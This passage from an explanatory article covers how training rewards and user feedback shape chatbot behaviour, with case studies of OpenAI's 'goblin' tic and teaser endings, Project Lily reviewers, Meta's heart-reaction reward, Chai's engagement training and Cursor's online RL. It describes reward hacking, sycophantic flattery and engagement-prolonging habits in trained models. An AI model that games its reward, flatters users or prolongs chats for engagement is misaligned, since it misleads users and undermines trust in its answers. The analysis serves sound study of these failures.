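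The percentage measures how often the reward favoured creatures, but not by how much. Even a small advantage could matter. As with length penalties, if the training method rescales scores within a group of attempts, a slight preference for goblins can decide which of several equally good answers the method reinforces.

OpenAI did not explain why the reward favored mentions of creatures. A likely reason is that "playful" is hard to define, and mentioning a gremlin in the machinery is an easy sign of it. Whatever scored the responses may have learned to treat such mentions as playfulness itself. The model then learned the easiest way to look playful, which makes this a mild case of reward hacking.

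### How a reward for one personality changed the others

The audit explained why goblins appeared in Nerdy responses, but not why a third of the mentions came from users who had not chosen Nerdy. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

To check whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI sampled responses during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and counted the mentions of creatures in each set. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented numbers, if mentions rose from 200 to 400 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 3 to 6 without it. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when using the Nerdy personality, only the first rate should have risen.

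This result makes sense because a reward changes the weights, which the model uses in every conversation, while a prompt affects only the conversations it appears in. The Nerdy reward didn't penalize goblins elsewhere, so it created no particular incentive to limit the habit to the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI also described a second route, a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
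2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

The fourth step can carry a habit from one model to the next, because the new model also imitates features of the examples that had nothing to do with why they were chosen. For example, an explanation of a computer bug might be chosen for its clarity but also mention a gremlin. Without the Nerdy prompt attached, the next model would learn from it that gremlins are a normal part of explaining bugs. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as unexplained mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

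The evidence for the transfer is good but not conclusive, and OpenAI seems about right to say that it "suggests" transfer. Some other part of the training could have raised both rates. The clean test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but OpenAI did not report doing that.

GPT-5.5 provides some further support. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. The habit clearly no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, and the creatures in the SFT data are an obvious possible source.

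A team that adds an optional personality may therefore change the product for people who never use it. The harm was small with goblins, but it could be greater if a company added an "encouraging coach" personality and rewarded it for praise. The default assistant might then give more praise too, even when someone asks whether a weak business plan is ready to show investors. That would be harder to discover because there is no single word to count.

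### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that most strongly elicited these mentions, but it didn't change the model's weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. Both changes were necessary because a new model trained without the reward could still learn the habit from old examples, and filtering the data would not help for long if the reward kept producing new ones.

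These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the model's references to goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Restarting a large training run to remove a verbal tic would have been hard to justify, so OpenAI addressed it in the Codex prompt instead. The prompt barred talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The rule appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the rule, for users who wanted the references back.

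The slow diagnosis is more worrying than the tic. About four months passed between the first check and the discovery that most goblins came from one personality. No test score had dropped, and a single goblin in an answer can be charming, so the habit became visible only when people read many answers or counted a word across them. OpenAI says the investigation gave it new tools for auditing behaviour. A company could run the comparison OpenAI made with Codex for every new reward. It would compare pairs of answers to the same request, find which words and habits earn a higher reward, and check whether they were intended.

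A company can also try to confine a trait to the personality it was meant for. It could create the personality with a prompt instead of training, though Canvas showed that a prompt can be less reliable. It could also run the same tasks during RL without the personality's prompt and penalise the trait there, so that the model learns to show it only when prompted, but this works only for traits that someone has thought to look for.

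The surest way to keep training for one feature or product from affecting other users is to keep separate weights. During the Canvas beta, users had to select the Canvas version of GPT-4o from the model menu, so everyone else kept the model they had. OpenAI's chat-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol similarly protects people who use Codex. But each additional version needs its own testing and computing capacity, and the protection ends if that version's outputs are used to train the next shared model.

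### Endings that tease the reader

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to the most-used model in ChatGPT. The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), focused on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and attributed the changes to user feedback. It also said that such problems don't always show up in benchmarks.

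About two weeks later, OpenAI changed the new model to use fewer teasers, which are closing lines that hint at something interesting but leave the user to ask for it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) gives OpenAI's examples, which include "If you want…" and an offer to reveal three things about the subject. The model could include those things in its answer instead. TechRadar had earlier described the teasers as a device to prolong the conversation for as long as possible, and had shown readers how to suppress them with custom instructions.

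That describes what a teaser does but doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted it. The announcement TechRadar quoted named the phrases but didn't explain their cause, so several explanations remain possible.

One possible explanation is that some part of the process rewarded longer conversations. Teasers invite replies, so if a reward or an A/B test counted replies, versions with more teasers would tend to win. Another is that human reviewers liked answers that ended with an offer of help, and training exaggerated this polite habit until the offers sounded like sales pitches. Or the phrases may have begun as an accident and spread through reused training data, as the goblins did.

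OpenAI could test these explanations with the method it used for the goblins. It could remove the last line from each of a large set of answers and see which reward signals give the shorter versions a lower score. If none does, the cause is probably the examples that the model imitated. The cause matters for more than style, because if a measure of engagement produced the teasers, it will probably produce some other behavior once they are gone.

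The correction is mildly reassuring because removing teasers may reduce the number of messages people send, whereas a company loses nothing by removing goblins. It suggests that OpenAI did not want the teasers once users had noticed them, but it is little evidence of how they arose.

### Project Lily

Because benchmarks miss problems of tone, OpenAI also pays people to look for them. In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and judge the answers (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The report drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The programme's aims included making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

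A contractor, whom OpenAI calls a prompt reviewer, starts with part or all of a real conversation. The reviewer summarises what the user was trying to do, then reads several versions of ChatGPT's reply, criticises them and rates each from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Writing the summary first probably helps, because the reviewer has to decide what the user needed before being influenced by a fluent answer.

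Many users probably do not know that a person might read their chats. Reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details before reviewers read the chats, though some get through. Reviewers also see a "user memories summary" of the user's past conversations, which can include personal circumstances or a location. ChatGPT can draw on these memories when it answers, so without them a reviewer could not tell a thoughtful reference to the user's situation from a strange guess.

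Under the guidelines, reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and mark it down for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis or too much "AI-speak", according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The preferred style is restrained and professional. ChatGPT may say it found some information but may not claim experiences it hasn't had, for example by introducing a tip with "as a chef, I like to..." or telling an unhappy user "I know what that's like."

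Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise check facts. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably handle fact-checking. This division makes sense, since a good judge of tone may know nothing about tax law, but it means that the ratings can reward a wrong answer. A reviewer who follows the guidelines might give a six to a reply that states an outdated tax threshold in calm, professional prose, and a three to one that states the correct threshold with three emojis and a compliment. If OpenAI trains a reward model on such ratings, the model will learn to prefer the outdated reply, and only a separate signal for correctness can counteract that preference.

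The guidelines also change often and sometimes contradict each other, one reviewer told 404 Media. Some change is inevitable, because a company that has just fixed one bad habit in its model will want reviewers to look for the next. But old ratings still reflect the old guidelines. Suppose reviewers gave replies that end with an offer of help a five in spring, then a three in summer after the guidelines changed. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both ratings, with no information about dates, would predict a four, which matches neither guideline. A company can avoid this by discarding old ratings, which leaves it with less data, or by recording which guidelines applied to each rating, which means collecting more.

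Rating one conversation at a time also tends to miss repetition. A reviewer who sees one mention of a goblin may enjoy it and give the reply a six, unaware that thousands of other replies mention goblins too. People who use ChatGPT every day do see the repetition, and it irritates them. The same applies to a single "If you want…" at the end of an answer. Reviewers can penalise such phrases once they are in the guidelines, but someone has to notice the pattern first, by counting across many conversations or listening to regular users.

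A style rule can also spread beyond the setting it was written for, as the Nerdy reward did. It makes sense for ChatGPT not to pretend to be a chef when someone asks how long to boil an egg, but a developer using the same model in a cooking game may want it to play one. If the ratings come only from ordinary chats, training may unintentionally make the model's role-play less convincing. Including some role-play in the rated conversations, with guidelines that allow it, would reduce this risk.

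Paid reviewers are useful because a company can ask them to disagree with the user. Someone who shares a mediocre poem may prefer a reply that calls it brilliant, but a reviewer told to penalise flattery can give that reply a low score. However, reviewers earn more than $50 an hour, and hundreds of them can read only a tiny fraction of the conversations of more than 900 million users. Users' own reactions are far more plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but users don't follow the reviewers' guidelines.

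## Turning users' reactions into a reward signal

A user who taps thumbs-up may mean that the answer was right, that it was kind, or that the chat is over, but the company records the same click each time. Before training on these clicks, the company has to guess what they usually mean and decide how much weight to give them relative to other rewards. Meta has published unusually detailed accounts of this work. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot on users' heart-emoji reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested several signals on the AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

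### What a product can record

Users' written messages are a signal too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. The table combines the paper's counts with Meta's.

| Signal | How common | Who gives it | What it can confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Sparse | People who bother to rate, often at the end of a chat | A good answer and a polite farewell |
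| Choice between two answers | As often as the company asks | Users who are shown two answers | Accuracy and a good first impression |
| Love reaction (heart emoji) | About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | Mostly people in personal or emotional chats | Quality and warmth |
| Follow-up message | 26.5% of WildChat messages try again with feedback; 1.25% are praise | People who still want something | A bad answer and a change of mind |
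| Continuing the chat | Recorded for every reply | Everyone | Interest and an unsolved problem |
| Retention | Recorded for every user | Everyone, days or weeks later | The model's answers and habit, price or rival products |

Someone who uses Meta AI only for spreadsheets has almost no influence on a model trained on heart reactions, because they rarely give any. Retention covers every user, but it doesn't show which of a hundred replies brought a person back. Han and colleagues found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from a response.

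Nie and colleagues found less obvious faults in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when they trained models to predict them. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, even a useful one, and save it for the final answer. The trained model therefore scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a chat, when replies are full of compliments and good wishes, so the model learned to score these highly too. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the reply's quality.

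Side-by-side choices avoid that last problem because both answers respond to the same message. But quick comparisons favour features that a reader can see at a glance. Even though trained annotators made the choices, Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers simply by these features.

### Meta's model of love

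Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and connected to lasting satisfaction. To test that connection, they compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active in their second week. When the share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying active were 8 percent higher. The odds were 5 percent higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7 percent lower for the same difference in thumbs-down.

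These effects are small. If 30 percent of users normally stay, 8 percent higher odds raise that to 31.6 percent. Users give hearts to only one message in a thousand, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. People who already like the product may give more hearts and come back more often, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

The team then built a reward model called P[Love], which estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the reply, with a label of 1 for a heart and 0 for none. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got a heart, so a classifier could be right 99.9 percent of the time by always predicting no heart. The team therefore raised the share of hearts to 10 percent of its one million examples. At the natural rate,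 it would take roughly 100 million messages to get those 100,000 hearts. P[Love] scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85 percent of the time.

A missing heart (0) is much weaker evidence than a heart (1), because users have to press and hold a message to find the heart and most never do. Each labelled reply also has no alternative answer to compare it with. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on full pairs. Real data is harder to learn from because the user's message may also help predict the label. For example, "thanks, goodnight" probably makes a heart more likely whatever the assistant replies. The random discarding removed this effect from the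 experiment.

Meta used P[Love] to train two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and compared them with a baseline trained without it. For all three, the training reward gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, scored by a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and 0.3 to safety. Each model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it toward the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta then measured the change in hearts in a live A/B test.

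| Version | Weight on Love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain raised hearts from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280. The 16 percent loss in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The average score fell by 0.25 points, and as such scores are usually interpreted, an answer that scores 0.25 points lower than another loses about 56 of 100 comparisons. The aggressive version was therefore worse, but not 16 percent less useful in any everyday sense. Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck the better balance.

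The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. P[Love] distinguished poorly between factual and false replies, so it did little to steer the model toward plain correct answers over cheerful wrong ones.

### How much weight is too much

Suppose someone asks whether a business plan is ready to show investors. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are:

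honest: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The two answers tie when w is 0.5, which is the flattering answer's loss on the main reward (0.2) divided by its gain in approval (0.4). Above that value, the flattering answer scores higher than the honest one.

That ratio is different for every pair of answers, so a weight that is safe for one question may be too high for another. If flattery lowers the main reward by only 0.02 and raises approval by 0.4, the flattering answer gets the higher total reward once w exceeds 0.05. This will happen wherever the main reward is nearly the same for both answers, for example when the model adds a compliment to a correct answer or praises a poem that no test can grade. A low weight on approval is therefore much better at preserving accuracy on facts the company can check than at preserving candour.

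Meta gave each reward its own set of prompts instead of adding up the scores for each answer in this way, and the weights set how much each reward counted in the training as a whole. The helpfulness reward therefore did not score replies to the Love prompts, so a cheerful but less useful reply could win there. The rewards affected one another only through the model's shared parameters, much as the Nerdy reward affected ChatGPT's other personalities.

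Han and colleagues suggest that future work count Love only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. With a minimum of 0.7 on the main reward, the flattering answer about the business plan would lose however much users liked it, but a flattering answer that scored 0.78 would still meet the minimum.

### A model that keeps saying goodbye

In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users often gave hearts as they were leaving, which is also when an assistant says goodbye. The goodbye probably didn't cause the heart, but a model trained to predict hearts cannot separate the two.

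The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye on every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. The moderate version didn't do this, but it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and in one example answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Both versions ended about half as many replies with a question as the baseline did. The resulting models tended to end conversations, even though Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to return.

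P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people seldom react with a heart when an assistant refuses a request. The team tried filtering such examples out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so it left them in and relied on the safety reward to counter the effect. The safety reward did not fully offset it, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions.

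Nie and colleagues were more cautious with their AI characters. They concluded that user signals were unsuitable for direct use in RL and made annotators' choices the main reward. They used predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only to help choose which candidate answers became examples for SFT. A faulty signal does less damage there because it only affects the choice among answers that existing models have already written, whereas in RL the model can keep moving toward whatever the signal overrates.

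One of the team's releases showed the danger of optimizing too hard against a reward model. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7 percent according to one trained on internal chats. Among people who used the characters, engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as a warning.

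Correcting the reward model is sometimes not enough, because the model being trained can also pick up bad habits from the conversations used in training. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

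### Head-to-head choices at OpenAI

OpenAI has trained on users' preferences too, although far less is public about its method. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on user signals. Millions of times a day, OpenAI asked a ChatGPT user to choose between two responses, and it turned these choices into a training signal. According to people involved in the training, the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

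Pre-release versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on its internal tests of science and reasoning, the Journal reported. Users evidently liked something those tests didn't measure. It may have been a real improvement, such as clearer explanations, or just a more agreeable tone, and a count of wins doesn't show which. Engineers kept relying on the signals in later updates, though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The sycophantic update of April 2025 also included a reward based on thumbs ratings.

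OpenAI remained interested in user signals after that episode. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune on December 2 that chief executive Sam Altman had warned about competition from Google in an internal memo. Altman declared a "code red" in the memo and called for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, a Futurism article that draws on the Journal's reporting. He also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers to the same prompt. Success there would be weak evidence that training on user choices had made a model better, because the leaderboard measures almost the same thing as the training signal.

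OpenAI seems to want reviewers' judgement as well as this feedback from users, perhaps because it has seen the effects of giving users' approval too much weight. Tangermann took the memo to mean that OpenAI would use the feedback instead of human professionals, even if its models became more sycophantic. But nine months later, the company was hiring hundreds of reviewers for Project Lily and telling them to penalise flattery.

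### Companion apps and longer chats

Engagement is at best a rough sign that a general assistant is helping people, but it is closer to what a companion app is meant to provide, since people use these apps to chat with AI characters for company or entertainment. Chai AI, which runs one, is open about training its models for engagement.

According to its timeline, Chai introduced its first in-house model in February 2023 because open models needed adapting for "social and engagement purposes". The next month it deployed a reward model trained directly on user signals. For each message, the chatbot produced four possible replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. This changed what users saw without changing the chatbot's weights. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the approach made conversations up to 70 percent longer, and Chai reported that retention rose by more than 30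 percent.

In May 2023 Chai used RL to make chat sessions less likely to end. A month later it introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals, to lengthen sessions and reduce how often users asked for a different reply. When it began training a new type of large model in November 2025, it said its goal was to increase revenue and screen time. The company says both rose by 25 percent after it deployed larger models that December.

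Chai AI's *Post Training to Achieve SOTA MoE* (2026), a June press release, credits a newer RL algorithm with a 4 percent increase in the share of users who return after 30 days. It doesn't specify whether the share rose from, say, 20 percent to 20.8 percent or to 24 percent. Chai's descriptions suggest that its rewards mostly predict events within a chat, such as a retry or the end of a session. The company then uses A/B tests to see whether users return.

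Meta's model learned from heart reactions to say goodbye too soon, but a reward for longer sessions could teach a model to answer every goodbye with a question. A bored user may want a longer chat, while another user may have meant to go to sleep an hour ago, and the two sessions can look identical in the data. Neither the timeline nor the press release mentions a competing reward for users' wellbeing. Without one, training would reward the model for prolonging both sessions.

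### Learning from follow-up messages

Written feedback can reduce this ambiguity because it often includes a reason. A thumbs-down on code shows only that someone was unhappy, while "it crashes when the file is empty" also shows what to fix. Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn of a conversation, 83 percent of users' messages in WildChat were new attempts with feedback.

They had a model rewrite answers that users were dissatisfied with, discarded rewrites that scored lower than the originals, and trained the model to prefer the remaining rewrites. A version of this method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. However, the users in that experiment were simulated and pointed only to steps that human checkers had already marked as wrong, which made their feedback more reliable than that of real users.

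Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer:

signal for a token = ln(probability given the user's next message / original probability)

For example, a user asks for only a yes or a no, gets "Yes, water is wet", and complains. When the model is given the complaint, it assigns a lower probability to the tokens after "Yes". If one token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.15, its signal is ln(0.25), or about −1.4, and training makes it less likely in similar answers. Tokens that become more likely get a positive signal.

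Training on 14,000 real conversations brought modest gains. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on a test of following instructions and from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a comparison of general answers. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on the general comparison but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding problems.

This method depends on how the model reacts to criticism. Suppose a user insists that a correct answer is false, and the model tends to back down. The words of the correct answer then become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, and training makes them less likely even for people who never complained. Kleine Buening and colleagues show mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises what the user in the conversation wants, which for some users is agreement.

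Praise also has problems as a reward signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found many complaints but little praise. In a larger automatic analysis, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so a company that rewards every praised answer would reward some answers the model should not have given.

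Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether complaints make good training data. They had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either using the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained smaller models to imitate the rewrites. Using the complaints generally helped on a set of short, simple questions. On longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score every time, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. This may be because a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

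In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the idea that such feedback is too noisy to use. They had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests. Some of the altered answers left out a crucial detail, so that, for example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts would delete every account. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback on the error. The researchers repeated the test with complaints from real conversations.

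| Model and data | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |

The researchers then looked at cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. For real complaints, an AI judge preferred that answer 54 percent of the time when the small model had written it and 34 percent when the large model had. If a developer uses such a judge to decide whether user feedback is worth collecting, the judge may reject corrections that only users could supply.

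This is good evidence that complaints contain useful information, but it doesn't show that training on them produces a better model. The real-conversation figures are also rough, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether a complaint had been resolved. Even an accurate complaint may apply to just one person. By Don-Yehiya and colleagues' count, only 47.9 percent of real complaints contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a model that learns from this indiscriminately may start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

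### Hired annotators are not typical users either

Paid annotators are an alternative to user signals, but Han and colleagues argue that they follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of ordinary users. They also lack the user's circumstances, so a reviewer who thinks a piece of code looks right may not know whether it works in the user's own project.

Annotators often disagree with one another too. Nie and colleagues asked three annotators which of two replies was more engaging. An untrained reward model matched a randomly selected annotator's choice 59 percent of the time, and training it on such choices raised this to 61.5 percent at most. Where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67 percent to between 71 and 73 percent. Much of what a single annotator prefers seems to be personal taste or chance, so a team that hires annotators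 still has to decide whose taste the model should learn.

The users who click may be just as unrepresentative. Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 85 percent seemed to want serious, formal responses and only 5 percent casual, humorous ones, yet training on users' heart reactions pushed Meta's model toward a bubbly tone. Meta AI may attract different people, but users who prefer formal responses may also never send hearts. If so, the data comes from people who like the new tone and leaves out those who dislike it.

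The WildChat users were more evenly divided on length, with 50 percent preferring expansive answers and 36 percent concise ones. A single reward will disappoint one group or the other. Jin and colleagues therefore gave their reward model a summary of each user's past preferences, so it could score the same answer differently for different people. This works well for preferences about length, but the summary could also record that someone likes to hear that they are right. The reward model would then score flattery higher for the people most receptive to it.

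## Training continuously on live product use

Meta logged users' heart reactions, trained on a large batch of them, and then tested the resulting models on users. Cursor has shortened this cycle to hours. It releases a model, records what programmers do with it, retrains it on their reactions and releases the result the same day. Cursor first did this with Tab, a small model that completes code as people type, and then with Composer, a larger agent it had already trained in simulated programming sessions.

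### When Tab should stay silent

Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor Tab predicts the next change to the code. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). For many of these requests, the model should suggest nothing. When a programmer has just opened an empty file, for example, even a perfect model couldn't predict what they will write.

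GitHub's rival tool Copilot dealt with this in 2022 by adding a second, much simpler model. This model used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to make a suggestion, because Tab already processes the code in far more detail than a filter with 11 inputs.

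Jain illustrates the reward with three values: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then:

average reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25 percent. A product team can set any other threshold t by using rewards of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. A team that thinks interruptions are worse than Cursor's example assumes might choose 0.6 and −0.4, and the model would learn to show a suggestion only when acceptance was at least 40 percent likely. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

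The training uses a policy gradient, which makes each action more or less likely according to the reward it earned:

direction of update = average of (reward × ∇ log π(action | code))

Here π(action | code) is the probability the model gives to an action, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Suppose Tab makes a suggestion in 400 of 1,000 similar situations, and users accept 40. The total reward is 40 × 0.75 − 360 × 0.25 = −60, so the update makes suggestions rarer in such situations. If users had accepted 240, the total would be +140 and suggestions would become more common.

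The 600 silent moments have a reward of zero and contribute nothing to the update. Silence becomes more common only because suggesting becomes less likely. When the model stays silent, nobody finds out whether the user would have accepted a suggestion. To learn this, the model has to keep some randomness and occasionally show a suggestion it would normally withhold, which means a few extra interruptions for users.

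### Why the data has to be fresh

The formula is correct only if the actions in the data came from the model that Cursor is updating. Suppose Monday's version often fills in a function's arguments in the wrong order, and users reject the result. After one update, the model rarely makes this mistake and tends to suggest something else. Monday's data contains very little evidence of whether users will like the new suggestions. Repeating the update on Monday's data would keep penalizing a mistake the model has mostly stopped making, and could make good suggestions that resemble it less likely.

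Developers can partly correct for using data from an older version by weighting its examples differently. If the old version made a certain suggestion 1 percent of the time and the new version makes it 50 percent of the time, each old example of that suggestion counts 50 times. But the estimate then depends heavily on a handful of clicks, which makes it very noisy.

Cursor's solution is to collect new data after every update. In September 2025, it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and gather the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives about 33 million in two hours. A company with a thousandth of the traffic would need months to receive as many, and its users might be writing different code by then.

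### What fewer suggestions achieved

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejected suggestions would fall about 30 percent, from 700 to 487.

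ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* points out that a model can raise its acceptance rate by withholding its weakest suggestions, without improving any of them. Withholding suggestions explains most of the increase but probably not all of it. Even if users would have rejected all 210 withheld suggestions, the rate would rise by only 27 percent (from 300 out of 1,000 to 300 out of 790). No real filter is that accurate, so the new model must also have made some suggestions that users were more willing to accept.

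They may have been more willing because the suggestions were shorter. *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports that a newer model raised this number by 20 percent. Cursor's reward also accounts for the size of suggestions, but Jain doesn't report whether the average suggestion became longer or shorter.

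### Composer's five-hour cycle

Users accept or reject a Tab suggestion within seconds. An agent such as Composer may take dozens of actions before the user reacts, and the user may then complain in writing or just correct the code. Cursor wanted to learn from these reactions because users are much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 Cursor post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method.

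The Cursor app records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns the responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs the updated model through its offline evaluations, including CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day. Users received these versions through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

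Such frequent releases make a slow decline hard to catch. Suppose each version is 0.2 points worse on CursorBench than the one before, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. After 20 versions, or about four days, the model is 4 points worse, even though no single release failed the check. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

Live training is also inefficient. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. If 15 out of 16 fail, the task is hard and one more failure means little. A real user makes a request once and gets one response, so if the user complains, Cursor can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was hard. Jackson and colleagues say each update needs a large batch of data because the signal is noisy.

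The need for fresh data makes live training more expensive. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that in simulated training, Cursor keeps its computers busy by generating new rollouts while it trains on earlier ones. It even updates the weights in the middle of a rollout, so some of the data is slightly out of date. Live training keeps much more strictly to on-policy data, so many of the chips sit idle while Cursor waits for users, according to Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Failures are also more serious in live training because they waste customers' time, not just computing time.

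Cursor can't use live training to create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback on it. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulations, then refines it using users' reactions. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the model for Cursor during training, called the live stage a "cherry on top".

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. The last column of the table gives one way each result could improve without better programming.

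| Measure | Change | Possible misleading cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% | The model attempts only safe edits |
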